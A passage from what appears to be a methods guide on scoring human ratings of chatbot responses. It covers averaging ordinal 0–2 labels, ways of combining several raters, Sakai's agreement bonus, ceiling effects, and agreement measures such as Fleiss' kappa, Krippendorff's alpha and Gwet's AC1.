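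Chen and colleagues, who study happiness, recommend the median, the middle label when all the labels are in order, because replacing 0, 1 and 2 with any other increasing scores cannot reverse the order of two medians. But on a three-level scale the median has so few possible values that it hardly distinguishes between systems. Of the ten systems in the two studies, nine have a median of 1 and the translation program has a median of 0. Chen and colleagues mainly mean the median of the unobserved feeling behind the answers, which has to be estimated with a statistical model such as ordinal regression.

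### Can an average reverse a rater's own preference?

The comparisons so far assume that the labels capture what the raters think of the responses. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that averaging can put two systems in the wrong order even for a single rater who sees all the steps as equal. They take their framework from the economics of choice under uncertainty:

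1. A chatbot is like a lottery. It could produce many different texts, each with some probability, so preferring one chatbot to another means preferring one lottery to another.
2. Each text has some value to the rater, which economists call its *utility*. A rating is an estimate of that value, and the mean rating is an estimate of the lottery's average value.
3. The means rank the systems correctly only if the rater always prefers the lottery with the higher average value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people do so if their preferences satisfy four axioms.
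4. The ratings must also measure value in equal steps, and different raters' values must be comparable.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that ratings often don't meet these requirements. One objection is the spacing problem again, since researchers cannot verify that a rater sees the steps as equal. They also show that equal steps are not enough, because a rater has to fit many different values into a few labels.

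Suppose a rater values each response somewhere between 0 and 3 but has to score it 0, 1 or 2. Values up to 1 get a 0, values above 1 and up to 2 get a 1, and higher values get a 2. System A's responses are all worth 1.9, so they all get a 1. Half of system B's responses are worth 1.1 and half are worth 2.1, so half get a 1 and half get a 2. The rater values A's responses more on average (1.9 against 1.6), but B has the higher mean score (1.5 against 1.0).

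A reversal like this happens when the true difference between two systems is smaller than the difference between their average rounding errors. A rounding error is never more than one step, so the problem affects only systems that are fairly close together. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that this is common, because a new system is often only slightly better than the old one. The two-share check doesn't catch the reversal, because it guards against uneven steps between levels and can't detect differences within a level. System B passes the check, with more 2s than A and just as many labels of at least 1.

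Another objection concerns *independence*, one of the four axioms. It requires that anyone who prefers system X to system Y still prefer X after both are mixed with the same third system in the same proportion. If the third system sometimes insults people, a company might refuse to release either mixture, so both would be equally useless to it even if X's ordinary responses were better. The 0, 1, 2 scale gives such failures very little weight. An insult can lower a response's score by at most 2 points, so one insult in every 1,000 responses lowers the mean by at most 0.002, about the gap between S2SA and TopicConcat.

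Their last objection is that raters may use the same scale differently. They argue that averaging across raters is safe only if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible responses and gives them the same scores. In machine translation, researchers can set the two ends of the scale by showing raters a correct translation and a terrible one. Casual conversation has too many kinds of good reply for researchers to do this. The objection is probably weaker for a rubric that defines each level than for a 1 to 5 scale without definitions, though some raters can still apply the definitions more strictly than others.

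### Asking for a preference between systems

For tasks like translation, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend keeping the ratings but using a continuous scale and showing raters examples of both extremes. For open-ended tasks such as storytelling, they propose *system-level probabilistic assessment*. Each rater reads outputs from both systems for the same few prompts, then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system is better than the other. Researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. Raters decide how to weigh a brilliant response against a terrible one, so researchers don't have to assume that raters maximize average value.

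Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried both methods on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Ninety crowd workers each read stories from all five sources for five prompts. The researchers expected workers to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to be indifferent between human stories and the largest model's. The new method's results matched all five expectations, while average ratings on a 1-to-5 scale matched only two.

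The experiment suggests that the new method detects differences more easily than averaging does, but it doesn't show that averaging reversed anyone's preferences. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, with gaps of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24 points, though the two smaller gaps were not statistically significant. The only result that clearly went against expectations was that the largest model's stories scored 0.39 points higher than the human ones. The researchers considered this a likely error because an earlier study had found that people could not tell the two apart. But people who can't tell which of two stories a person wrote may still like one of them better.

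However, the method estimates how likely a preference is but not how strong, so it cannot show whether an improvement is large enough to matter. Raters also need to see several outputs from each system, and the researchers recommend at least four. In a test with computer-generated images, people who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly confident, probably because they failed to imagine how much a system's output varies.

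### The case for averaging

The strict view of ordinal scales goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who argued in 1946 that researchers should use only statistics whose results do not depend on how they number the levels. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on research into how people use computers, notes that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5. *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables* (Schröder and Yitzhaki, 2017) uses examples to show that such renumbering can affect the results of well-being studies.

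Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, explains Stevens's reasoning but sees little reason to follow his rules rigidly. Researchers who score satisfaction from 1 to 4 may not care whether their conclusion would hold with scores of 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, because they never claimed it would. Most statistical tests make assumptions about how the data are distributed and none about the type of scale. Stevens himself allowed "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal data, because it often leads to useful results.

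Williams's first point works well against extreme scorings, since few people would seriously argue that a generic response is worth 0.01 points, or 1.99. But S2SA and TopicConcat change places when a rating of 1 is worth about 0.97 points, and nobody can dismiss 0.95 as an absurd value. Williams also rejects the common defense of averages that adding up many ordinal ratings produces an interval scale. The total may follow a smoother distribution, but adding ratings provides no information about the size of the steps between them, so having five raters instead of one doesn't make the steps equal.

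A better defense is to give a reason for the spacing between scores. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, argues that turning ordered categories into numbers is legitimate if there is an outside reason for each number. Professors' ranks are only ordinal, for example, but each rank has a salary, so a university can sensibly average its professors' salaries. In Moffat's web search example, four grades of relevance are worth 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so the middle step is twice as large as the others.

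Chatbot researchers could base the point values on how users behave. Suppose users continue a conversation 40% of the time after a response that scores 0, 55% of the time after a 1, and 80% of the time after a 2. Compared with a 0, the rate is 15 percentage points higher after a 1 and 40 higher after a 2, so if a 2 is still worth 2 points, a 1 should be worth 2 × 15/40 = 0.75 points. The mean would then reflect the chance that a user keeps talking, although a researcher who cared more about accuracy might want different values.

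Even without such data, the spacing may not be very uneven. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked roughly 1,100 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then had the same people place the eleven possible answers along a line to show how far apart they had understood them to be. Their index of unevenness is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average among people who passed the study's checks was 0.174 after corrections for careless answers, and very few people scored above 0.5.

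On a three-level scale, this index is the distance between w and 1, so an unevenness of 0.174 means a rating of 1 is worth either 0.83 or 1.17 points. Spacing that uneven would be enough to reverse the order of S2SA and TopicConcat, and just enough to reverse the retrieval system and NRM-glo. It would not come close to reversing TA-Seq2Seq and TopicAttention.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because people who rate their lives from 0 to 10 see evenly spaced numbers, while chatbot raters choose between definitions such as "too universal" and "informative and interesting", which don't suggest equal steps.

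Kaiser and Lepinteur also reanalyzed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published studies of well-being. About 60% could change sign if the answers were rescored in some way that kept their order, but only about 25% could under a plausible rescoring. Almost none of the statistically significant main results could. The relative sizes of effects were much less stable, so there is more reason to doubt a claim that one change to a chatbot helped twice as much as another than a claim that both helped.

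They found little sign of the rounding problem either, since questions with separate answers and questions with a continuous scale gave nearly identical results. But a three-level scale is coarser than an eleven-level one, so each level can hide larger differences.

### Two qualities in one number

When raters score relevance and informativeness separately, researchers can average the two scores into one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say it is standard practice to evaluate generated text by taking an unweighted average of several qualities, and they object that this assumes the qualities are equally important. This assumption is in addition to the one about spacing.

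Suppose system A averages 1.6 for relevance and 1.0 for informativeness, and system B averages 1.3 and 1.4. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, 1.35 to 1.30. If relevance counts for 60% of the total, A scores higher, 1.36 to 1.34. The right weighting depends on what the chatbot is for. A customer service chatbot that answers the wrong question wastes people's time, while a chatbot meant for entertainment can probably go off topic occasionally without much harm. A 1 may also be worth a different amount on each scale, so the overall score depends on three choices: the value of a 1 for relevance, the value of a 1 for informativeness, and the weight given to each quality.

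Averaging also lets one quality make up for the other. A response with 2 for relevance and 0 for informativeness averages 1, as does one with 1 for each. Moffat points out that pairs of ordinal labels have no complete order of their own. A response that scores 2 and 1 is clearly better than one that scores 1 and 1, but the labels alone do not determine whether 2 and 0 is better than 1 and 1. On some rubrics, a response with 0 for relevance and 2 for informativeness also averages 1, although it is useless as a reply. PLATO-2's rule that an incoherent response gets 0 for both qualities prevents this, but it also gives coherence more than half of the influence on a supposedly equally weighted score.

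The two-share check also works for a combined average of relevance and informativeness. If system A passes the check against system B on both qualities, A has the higher combined average for any spacing of either scale and any positive weights. If A passes on one quality and B on the other, the order depends on the weights, and the researchers can publish the two results separately and let readers weigh them.

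Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking raters which system they prefer overall, as well as asking about each quality. Researchers then don't have to choose the weights, but the raters apply unrecorded weights of their own. The raters in the 2019 PLATO study, for example, seem to have given informativeness very little weight.

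## How should several raters' scores be combined and their spread reported?

Suppose three raters give one response 0, 2 and 2, and another response 1, 1 and 2. Both responses average about 1.33, but a majority vote gives the first a 2 and the second a 1. Whether the two responses count as equally good therefore depends on how the scores are combined.

### Sum, mean, median or majority vote

Three raters can produce ten combinations of labels, ignoring who gave which. The common rules disagree about several of them.

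| Labels | Sum | Mean | Median | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | No majority |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

The sum and the mean rank responses the same way if every response has the same number of raters. If some have four raters and others six, the sum favors the ones with six, so the mean is safer.

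With three raters, the median and the majority vote differ only when the labels are 0, 1 and 2, which give a median of 1 but no majority. Researchers can score such a response 1, ask a fourth rater, or leave it out, but leaving these responses out removes every case in which no two raters agreed.

Published studies combine raters' scores in different ways. The 2015 Weibo study averaged all the labels from its five raters. In NTCIR-13, Shang and colleagues added up three raters' labels in the Chinese part and averaged five raters' labels in the Japanese part. For PLATO-2, Bao and colleagues took a majority vote among three crowd workers, but their description doesn't mention three-way ties. None of these studies used the median.

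A majority vote makes sense if each response has a correct score that raters occasionally get wrong, because the vote discards their errors. It makes less sense for matters of taste, where the outvoted rater has not made a mistake.

Voting also changes the gaps between systems. Suppose a system gets only 1s and 2s, and each label has the same chance of being a 2, regardless of the response or rater. The table compares the average of all labels with the average after a majority vote among three raters.

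| Chance that a label is 2 | Mean of all labels | Mean after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 60% | 1.600 | 1.648 |
| 80% | 1.800 | 1.896 |
| 90% | 1.900 | 1.972 |

Voting widens the gap between the first two systems from 0.100 to 0.148 and narrows the gap between the last two from 0.100 to 0.076. The effect is weaker with real labels, because raters tend to agree about responses that are clearly good or clearly bad. Even so, researchers shouldn't compare a mean of votes in one study with a mean of labels in another.

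### A bonus for agreement

The sum treats 0, 2, 2 and 1, 1, 2 as equal, although one rater thought the first response was unusable. Sakai (2017), in *Unanimity-Aware Gain for Highly Subjective Assessments*, proposed keeping the sum but adding a bonus when raters agree. If N is the number of raters, M is the highest possible label, and R is the range (the highest label the response received minus the lowest), then

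score = sum + p × N × (M − R).

A response whose labels sum to 0 keeps a score of 0, so it gets no bonus when raters agree that it is worthless. The researcher sets the size of the bonus by choosing p, a number from 0 to 1. When the raters agree completely, the bonus has the same effect as adding p × N imaginary raters who give the top score.

With three raters, M = 2 and p = 0.2, each level of agreement adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. The labels 1, 1, 2 sum to 4 and have a range of 1, so the combined score is 4 + 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 4.6. The labels 0, 2, 2 also sum to 4, but their range is 2, so the score stays at 4.

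| Labels | Sum | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Three ratings of 1 get a higher combined score than ratings of 0, 2 and 2 when p, the weight given to agreement among raters, is 0.2, but not when it is 0.1. The NTCIR-13 organizers used 0.2 and called the choice arbitrary.

In the last column, 1, 1, 1 scores higher than 1, 1, 2, so a response loses points because one rater liked it more. Raising a label by one point adds 1 to the sum, but it can also widen the range by one level, which subtracts p × N points, so the score falls if p × N is greater than 1. With p = 0.2, that can happen once there are more than five raters. In one of Sakai's examples, which is exactly at this limit, four of five raters give an item 0, and the item scores 3 points whether the fifth rater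 gives it 1, 2 or 3. Sakai suggested p = 0.1 for researchers who find this undesirable.

Sakai also considered a harsher rule, adapted from earlier work by Jiyi Li and Masatoshi Yoshikawa, that multiplies the sum by 1 − R/M. Ratings of 0, 2 and 2 would then score 0, the same as three 0s, even though two raters gave the response full marks.

Sakai recommended the bonus only to researchers who accept that agreement should count in an item's favor. A response labeled 0, 2, 2 might be a joke that two people enjoyed and one didn't get. A company that sells an entertaining chatbot may prefer that response to one that everyone finds acceptable, while a bank probably would not. The range is also a crude measure of disagreement, because one careless 0 removes the whole bonus however many other raters agree. Sakai mentioned a possible variant that discards outlying labels first.

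### The effect in NTCIR-13

Shang and colleagues tested the bonus on a large scale in the Chinese part of NTCIR-13, where 22 teams submitted 120 runs. A run is one system's answers to all 100 test posts, and each answer was a ranked list of up to ten responses. Shang and colleagues calculated the results twice, first with the plain sums and then with the bonus.

One of the three measures uses only the first response in each list and divides its points by those of the best response available for that post. The other two also use responses further down the list.

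The rankings barely changed. The organizers compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and got values between 0.985 and 0.990 on the three measures. At 0.985, about 54 of the 7,140 pairs of runs changed order. A run from the search company Sogou and Tsinghua University came first on every measure under both rules.

The bonus did change a few conclusions about individual pairs of runs. The organizers compared each team's best run with every other team's, making 231 pairs on each measure. Three more differences became statistically significant on the first-response measure and one more on another. All four had narrowly missed the threshold under the official rule.

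This doesn't show that the bonus makes an evaluation more sensitive. In Sakai's earlier simulations, with five simulated raters and labels from 0 to 2, three differences became significant on one measure and two stopped being significant on another. Those simulations replaced real labels with random numbers, so they are a poor guide to how often significance changes with human raters.

The winning run generated its responses and scored higher than the best run that retrieved existing ones, but the difference wasn't significant. The organizers concluded that it was too early to call generated responses better.

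### Divided raters or uneven responses?

A system's score distribution doesn't show whether its raters disagreed. If half of a system's labels are 2s and half are 0s, the raters may have agreed on every response, giving 2 to half of them and 0 to the rest, or they may have split evenly on every response. In the first case, the developers should look for what the responses that scored 0 have in common. In the second, they should find out why people react differently, or whether the rubric is unclear.

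The usual measure of spread, the variance, separates the two cases. It is the average squared distance from the mean. If every response has the same number of raters, then

variance of all labels = variance of the responses' means + average variance within a response.

Both versions of the system have a total variance of 1, but it comes entirely from differences between responses in the first and entirely from raters' disagreement about the same response in the second. If a study publishes only the overall variance, or its square root, the standard deviation, readers can't tell which case applies.

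The two examples at the start of this section also differ in the variance within a response, which is 0.89 for scores of 0, 2, 2 and 0.22 for scores of 1, 1, 2.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Researchers can also keep the full distribution of a response's labels instead of reducing it to one number. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2017), Sakai designed a task in which a program reads a customer's conversation with a helpdesk and predicts how many raters will choose each quality level. With ten raters and five levels, a program might predict two raters at each level when the real counts are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 5. Sakai wanted programs to reflect customers' diverse views, not just those of an imaginary average person.

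The design led to two evaluations called DialEval. *Overview of the NTCIR-15 Dialogue Evaluation (DialEval-1) Task* (Zeng, Kato and colleagues, 2020) describes a test with 300 conversations and 20 raters per conversation. *Overview of the NTCIR-16 Dialogue Evaluation (DialEval-2) Task* (Tao and Sakai, 2022) describes one with 65 new conversations and the same number of raters for each. Raters gave three scores from −2 to 2, for how far the helpdesk had solved the problem, how satisfied the customer would be, and how efficiently the two had communicated.

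Both evaluations needed a way to measure how far a predicted distribution was from the real one. One of their measures, *normalized match distance*, works as follows:

1. For each distribution, add up the shares from the lowest level upward.
2. At each level, take the difference between the two running totals, ignoring its sign.
3. Add up these differences and divide by the number of levels minus one.

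The same steps give the distance between the two responses from the start of this section.

| Labels | Share at 0 | Share at 0 or 1 | Share at 0, 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Difference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The distance is (1/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 1/3, although the two responses have the same mean.

Because the measure compares running totals, it takes the order of the levels into account. If every rater gives a response 0, a prediction that they will all give it 1 is at a distance of 0.5, and a prediction that they will all give it 2 is at a distance of 1. Sakai pointed out that several standard measures treat the levels as unrelated categories and give both predictions the worst possible score.

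The DialEval-1 results show that a single label can describe raters' opinions less well than a forecast of their disagreement, even when the label is the most popular choice. One baseline used the real ratings to find the most popular level, then predicted that all 20 raters would choose it. On efficiency in the Chinese conversations, its average distance from the real distributions was 0.178. The best program predicted a spread of opinions without seeing the real ratings, and its average distance was 0.114.

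Match distance measures how different two distributions are, but not which is better. Measuring each response's distance from the ideal, in which every rater gives a 2, ranks responses exactly as the mean does, because on the 0, 1, 2 scale that distance always equals (2 − mean) / 2. The ratings 0, 2, 2 and 1, 1, 2 therefore tie again. Keeping the distribution is useful for describing disagreement or testing predictions of it, but to rank responses, researchers still have to decide how much disagreement matters.

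Other language researchers have also begun to keep raters' disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted how people would label texts. One of its four datasets contains about 7,000 context-response pairs, and four to six observers rated how sarcastic each response was from 1 to 6. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Two observers rated it 1, one rated it 2 and one rated it 3, so the target distribution was 50% at 1, 25% at 2, 25% at 3 and 0% at the higher ratings. The organizers scored predictions of these distributions with a version of the match distance.

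In a second task, teams had to predict what a particular observer would answer. This was possible only because the organizers had published every label with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. Researchers who rate chatbots can use such codes to check whether one unusually strict rater gave most of a system's 0s.

The fewer the raters, the less detail the distribution of their scores can show. If 20% of all potential raters would give a response 0, the chance that no one in a random sample of raters does so is 51% with three raters, 33% with five and about 1% with 20. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) found in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* that five labels per online comment were enough to show meaningful patterns of disagreement about whether comments were toxic, though chatbot responses may need more or fewer.

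### When almost every response gets a 2

If nearly all the labels are the same, no way of combining them helps much. A *ceiling effect* occurs when most responses get the top score, so the scale no longer distinguishes good responses from better ones.

In 2020, Bao and colleagues compared PLATO-2 with other chatbots by having each one play both sides of its conversations. They started the conversations with chosen questions because chatbots that begin with "Hi!" tend to exchange greetings and stay on shallow topics, which hides their weaknesses. Three crowd workers then scored one speaker's side of 50 conversations per chatbot, and the researchers used a majority vote to decide each final score.

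| System | Coherence | Informativeness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO (2019) | 0.568 | 0.564 | 0.340 |
| DialoGPT | 0.720 | 0.712 | 0.340 |
| PLATO-2, small version | 1.572 | 1.620 | 1.300 |
| Blender | 1.856 | 1.816 | 1.820 |
| PLATO-2, full version | 1.920 | 1.892 | 1.840 |

The scale easily separates the weaker systems. On coherence, the small PLATO-2 scores 0.852 points higher than DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. The full PLATO-2 scores only 0.064 higher than Blender, but because the scale stops at 2, a perfect system would have scored only 0.144 higher.

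Each conversation had ten turns, five from each speaker, so 50 conversations gave 250 responses per system. Blender's average coherence score therefore corresponds to 464 of a possible 500 points, and PLATO-2's to 480. Between 86% and 93% of Blender's responses must have scored 2, depending on how many of the others scored 1 and how many scored 0. Engagingness is scored once per conversation, so the difference between 1.840 and 1.820 is a total of one point across 50 conversations.

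The rubric causes part of the problem, because any coherent response gets a 2 and a perceptive or funny one can't score higher. Once two systems are nearly always coherent, further improvements don't change their scores, and the remaining difference depends on a few failures. Taking the majority vote may shrink that difference further, because it discards the score of a lone rater who spots a flaw.

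When the researchers asked raters which chatbot had discussed the starting topic in more depth, they chose PLATO-2 24 times and Blender 8 times, with 18 ties. Depth is different from coherence, so this doesn't show that the coherence scores of 1.920 and 1.856 were wrong, but it suggests that the two systems differed more than those scores imply.

Current chatbots are much better than either system, so a coherence score from 0 to 2 probably separates them even less. To keep scores from clustering at 2, researchers can choose harder contexts or require more for a 2.

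### What to report

The Japanese part of NTCIR-13 shows how much a mean can depend on the scoring rule. Five raters judged responses to 100 comments on news stories, and Shang and colleagues turned their judgments into labels under two rules. Both rules gave 0 to any response that was not fluent and coherent, and 2 to any that was fluent, coherent, fully informative and clearly tied to the comment. The lenient rule gave all other responses a 1. The strict rule did the same, except that it gave 0 to responses with no information or no real connection to the comment. The means below are calculated from the published share of each label for each system's first response.

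| Source of responses | Share of 2s | Share of 1s and 2s, lenient | Mean, lenient | Mean, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's original replies | 47.2% | 89.8% | 1.370 | 1.338 |
| Kyoto Institute of Technology, retrieval | 18.0% | 82.4% | 1.004 | 0.812 |
| Tokushima University, fixed patterns | 2.8% | 98.4% | 1.012 | 0.168 |

The two systems have almost the same mean under the lenient rule, but the Tokushima system scores far lower when the strict rule is applied to the same judgments. Its responses were acceptable more often than people's own replies but almost never earned a 2.

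A report of 0, 1 and 2 ratings should therefore include:

- the percentage of labels at 0, 1 and 2 for each system, as well as the mean
- the number of raters who scored each response, and whether it varied
- the rule for combining their labels, including what happened to ties, and the average variance within a response
- the number of contexts, conversations and responses, counted separately
- the full rubric, with the wording that raters saw and any rule that turned several judgments into one score
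- every individual label, with codes for the response, the system and the rater

Other researchers can use the individual labels to calculate most of the other figures or apply a different rule, so Sakai recommended keeping the labels in test collections. The simulations of the agreement bonus had to use random numbers because the Chinese data from NTCIR-12 contained only one final grade for each response.

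## How far do raters agree, and what does agreement show?

Studies with several raters usually report how well the raters agreed. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, the most common measure is *Fleiss' kappa*, which compares the raters' actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

Agreement on a response is the share of rater pairs that gave it the same score. Five raters form ten pairs. If they score a response 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, three pairs match on 2 and one pair matches on 1, so agreement is 4 out of 10. The average over all responses is the *observed agreement*.

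*Chance agreement* is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels match. NRM-hyb, the best system in the 2015 Weibo study, got 39.3% 2s, 37.1% 1s and 23.6% 0s, so its chance agreement is

0.393² + 0.371² + 0.236² = 0.348.

Kappa is then

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

So 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance.

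### From kappa back to agreement

Readers can run the formula backwards when a study publishes both kappa and the label shares. NRM-hyb's kappa was 0.309, so its observed agreement was

0.348 + 0.309 × (1 − 0.348) = 0.549.

Two raters who scored the same NRM-hyb response gave it the same label about 55% of the time. For TA-Seq2Seq, the best system in the 2017 study of topic words, the figure is about 90%. The table gives the figures for all ten systems in the two studies. The calculation assumes that each kappa was based on that system's labels alone.

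| System | Study | Kappa | Chance agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRM-loc | Shang and colleagues | 0.247 | 34% | 50% |
| NRM-hyb | Shang and colleagues | 0.309 | 35% | 55% |
| Retrieval | Shang and colleagues | 0.346 | 34% | 57% |
| NRM-glo | Shang and colleagues | 0.397 | 34% | 60% |
| Machine translation | Shang and colleagues | 0.448 | 60% | 78% |
| TopicConcat | Xing and colleagues | 0.663 | 34% | 78% |
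| S2SA-MMI | Xing and colleagues | 0.785 | 33% | 86% |
| S2SA | Xing and colleagues | 0.812 | 34% | 87% |
| TopicAttention | Xing and colleagues | 0.830 | 35% | 89% |
| TA-Seq2Seq | Xing and colleagues | 0.842 | 35% | 90% |

The translation program and TopicConcat have the same observed agreement but very different kappas. Three quarters of the translation program's labels were 0s, so two raters would often have matched by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is lower for the translation program.

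For PLATO-2, Bao and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.466 among three crowd workers. They published mean scores but not how often raters gave each score, so readers cannot convert the kappa into percentage agreement.

Whether these values count as good depends on the scale used. Shang and colleagues called values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair" and their 0.448 "moderate", using labels from a widely used 1977 scale. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, recommended discarding data below 0.67 and drawing only tentative conclusions below 0.8. By that standard, researchers would have to discard all the data from the 2015 study and the ratings of TopicConcat.

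*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers that included a human evaluation, drawn from ten years of conferences on computer-generated language. Only 24 reported any measure of agreement. Five of those used Fleiss' kappa, with an average of 0.53. The thresholds for labelling levels of agreement are arbitrary, and a percentage like 55% is probably more informative than the word "fair".

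### Why is the range so wide?

The 2015 and 2017 studies used the same three levels and similar kinds of systems, yet kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 in 2015 and from 0.66 to 0.84 in 2017. Obvious failures explain some of the variation within the 2015 study. Shang and colleagues pointed out that the translation program often made fluency and grammar errors, which raters could easily agree to call unsuitable. Observed agreement, which was 78% for the translation program and no more than 60% for any other system, supports this explanation more strongly than kappa does.

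The gap between the studies is harder to explain, and the possible reasons are conjecture. The rubrics may have made a difference. A rater in 2015 had to decide whether a response would suit a particular scenario, and people differ in the scenarios they can imagine. The 2017 rubric illustrated a 1 with stock phrases such as "Me too", which are easy to recognize. It also gave 0 to any response containing the placeholder that a system printed for a word outside its vocabulary, which takes no judgment to spot. The 2017 raters may also have been more alike, since there were three of them instead of five.

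Repetition in the responses cannot be the main reason for the agreement. Repetitive systems may be easier to score, because a rater who has settled on a score for "I don't know" can use it every time, and S2SA used only 604 different words in all its test responses. But TA-Seq2Seq used 1,355, and its raters agreed even more. Researchers could test the other explanations by having the same people score the same responses under both rubrics.

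Kappa also depends on which responses the raters see. Pooling the labels of all the 2015 systems except the translation program gives a kappa of about 0.33. Adding the translation program raises it to about 0.39, with the same raters and rubric. A study can therefore report a higher kappa just because it includes one very bad system, and a study that compares several good systems tends to get a lower one.

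### Small and large disagreements

Fleiss' kappa treats the scores 0, 1 and 2 as unrelated categories, so it gives a disagreement between 0 and 2 the same weight as one between 1 and 2. On an ordered scale, the first disagreement is surely more serious.

Suppose two raters score the same 200 responses, and each gives 60 zeros, 80 ones and 60 twos. They agree on 140 responses. In one version, all 60 disagreements are between neighboring levels, half between 0 and 1 and half between 1 and 2. In the other, all 60 are between 0 and 2.

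| Measure | Neighboring levels only | 0 against 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Plain kappa | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.75 | 0.00 |

*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit when two raters' scores are close. The linear version counts a two-level disagreement as twice as bad as a one-level disagreement, and the quadratic version counts it as four times as bad. Plain kappa is the same for both versions of the example, although a developer would want to know that the second pair of raters gave opposite ratings to 60 responses.

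Weighted kappa works for two raters. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes two alternatives that work for more. *Krippendorff's alpha* is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance,

and researchers choose how to measure the distance between two labels. They can treat the levels as categories, as an order or as equal steps. Alpha also copes with missing labels, while Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of raters for every response. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses.

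The quadratic version of kappa, the equal-steps version of alpha and the intraclass correlation all assume equal steps between the levels. A mean also assumes this, so any of these measures matches a published mean better than plain kappa does. The version of alpha for ordered levels avoids the assumption. Amidei and colleagues found that nine of the 24 papers that reported agreement used a measure that did not fit their data.

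### Agreement when almost everything gets a 2

As systems improve and most labels become 2s, kappa can fall to almost nothing even though raters nearly always agree. Suppose 95% of labels are 2s, 3% are 1s and 2% are 0s, and two raters give the same label to 92% of responses. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.03² + 0.02² = 0.904, so

kappa = (0.920 − 0.904) / (1 − 0.904) ≈ 0.17.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. James recommends considering *Gwet's AC1*, or its weighted form *AC2* for ordered levels, because their estimates of chance agreement are more stable when one label dominates. In this example, AC1 puts chance agreement at only 0.048, which gives a score of 0.92. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) reported an AC2 of 0.72 between human raters of a chatbot that adapts its answers to what the user already knows.

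Although 0.17 and 0.92 are far apart, both correctly describe the same 100 responses. Both raters gave a 2 to 91 of them. Each rater marked down five, and they agreed on only one of the nine responses that at least one of them marked down. They therefore agree that the system is nearly always fine but disagree about where it fails. The 0.17 is more useful to a developer who wants to collect the bad responses and fix them.

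Other measures can look reassuring for the same reason. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of generated text in several languages, used an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the variance under complete disagreement, where half the raters choose each end of the scale. The overall value was 0.84, which the paper takes as evidence that the ratings are reliable. But ratings can be far from complete disagreement without being reliable. On a 0, 1, 2 scale, raters who picked their labels at random would score at least 0.33 on such an index, and the two raters above would score at least 0.92.

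### One rater or an average of several

Kappa describes how well individual raters match, but most studies use the average of several raters, which is steadier. *Single-rater reliability* is how well one rater's scores reproduce the differences between items that other raters see. Call it r, and suppose it is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between items. The remaining share, 1 − r, comes from the raters. Averaging k raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the rest by k, so the reliability of the average is

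r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If the correlation r between two raters is 0.30, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives a reliability of 0.46 for the average of two raters' scores, 0.56 for three, 0.68 for five and 0.81 for ten. The first few extra raters raise reliability the most.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of reliability in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* They recruited 124 crowd workers to judge 200 conversations in which one person recommends movies to another. Each worker read nine of the conversations, plus a deliberately bad one as a check, and imagined being the person who wanted a recommendation. For each conversation, the worker rated 18 qualities by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale of 1 to 5. After removing seven workers' submissions, the researchers had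 1,053 sets of ratings, or about five per conversation.

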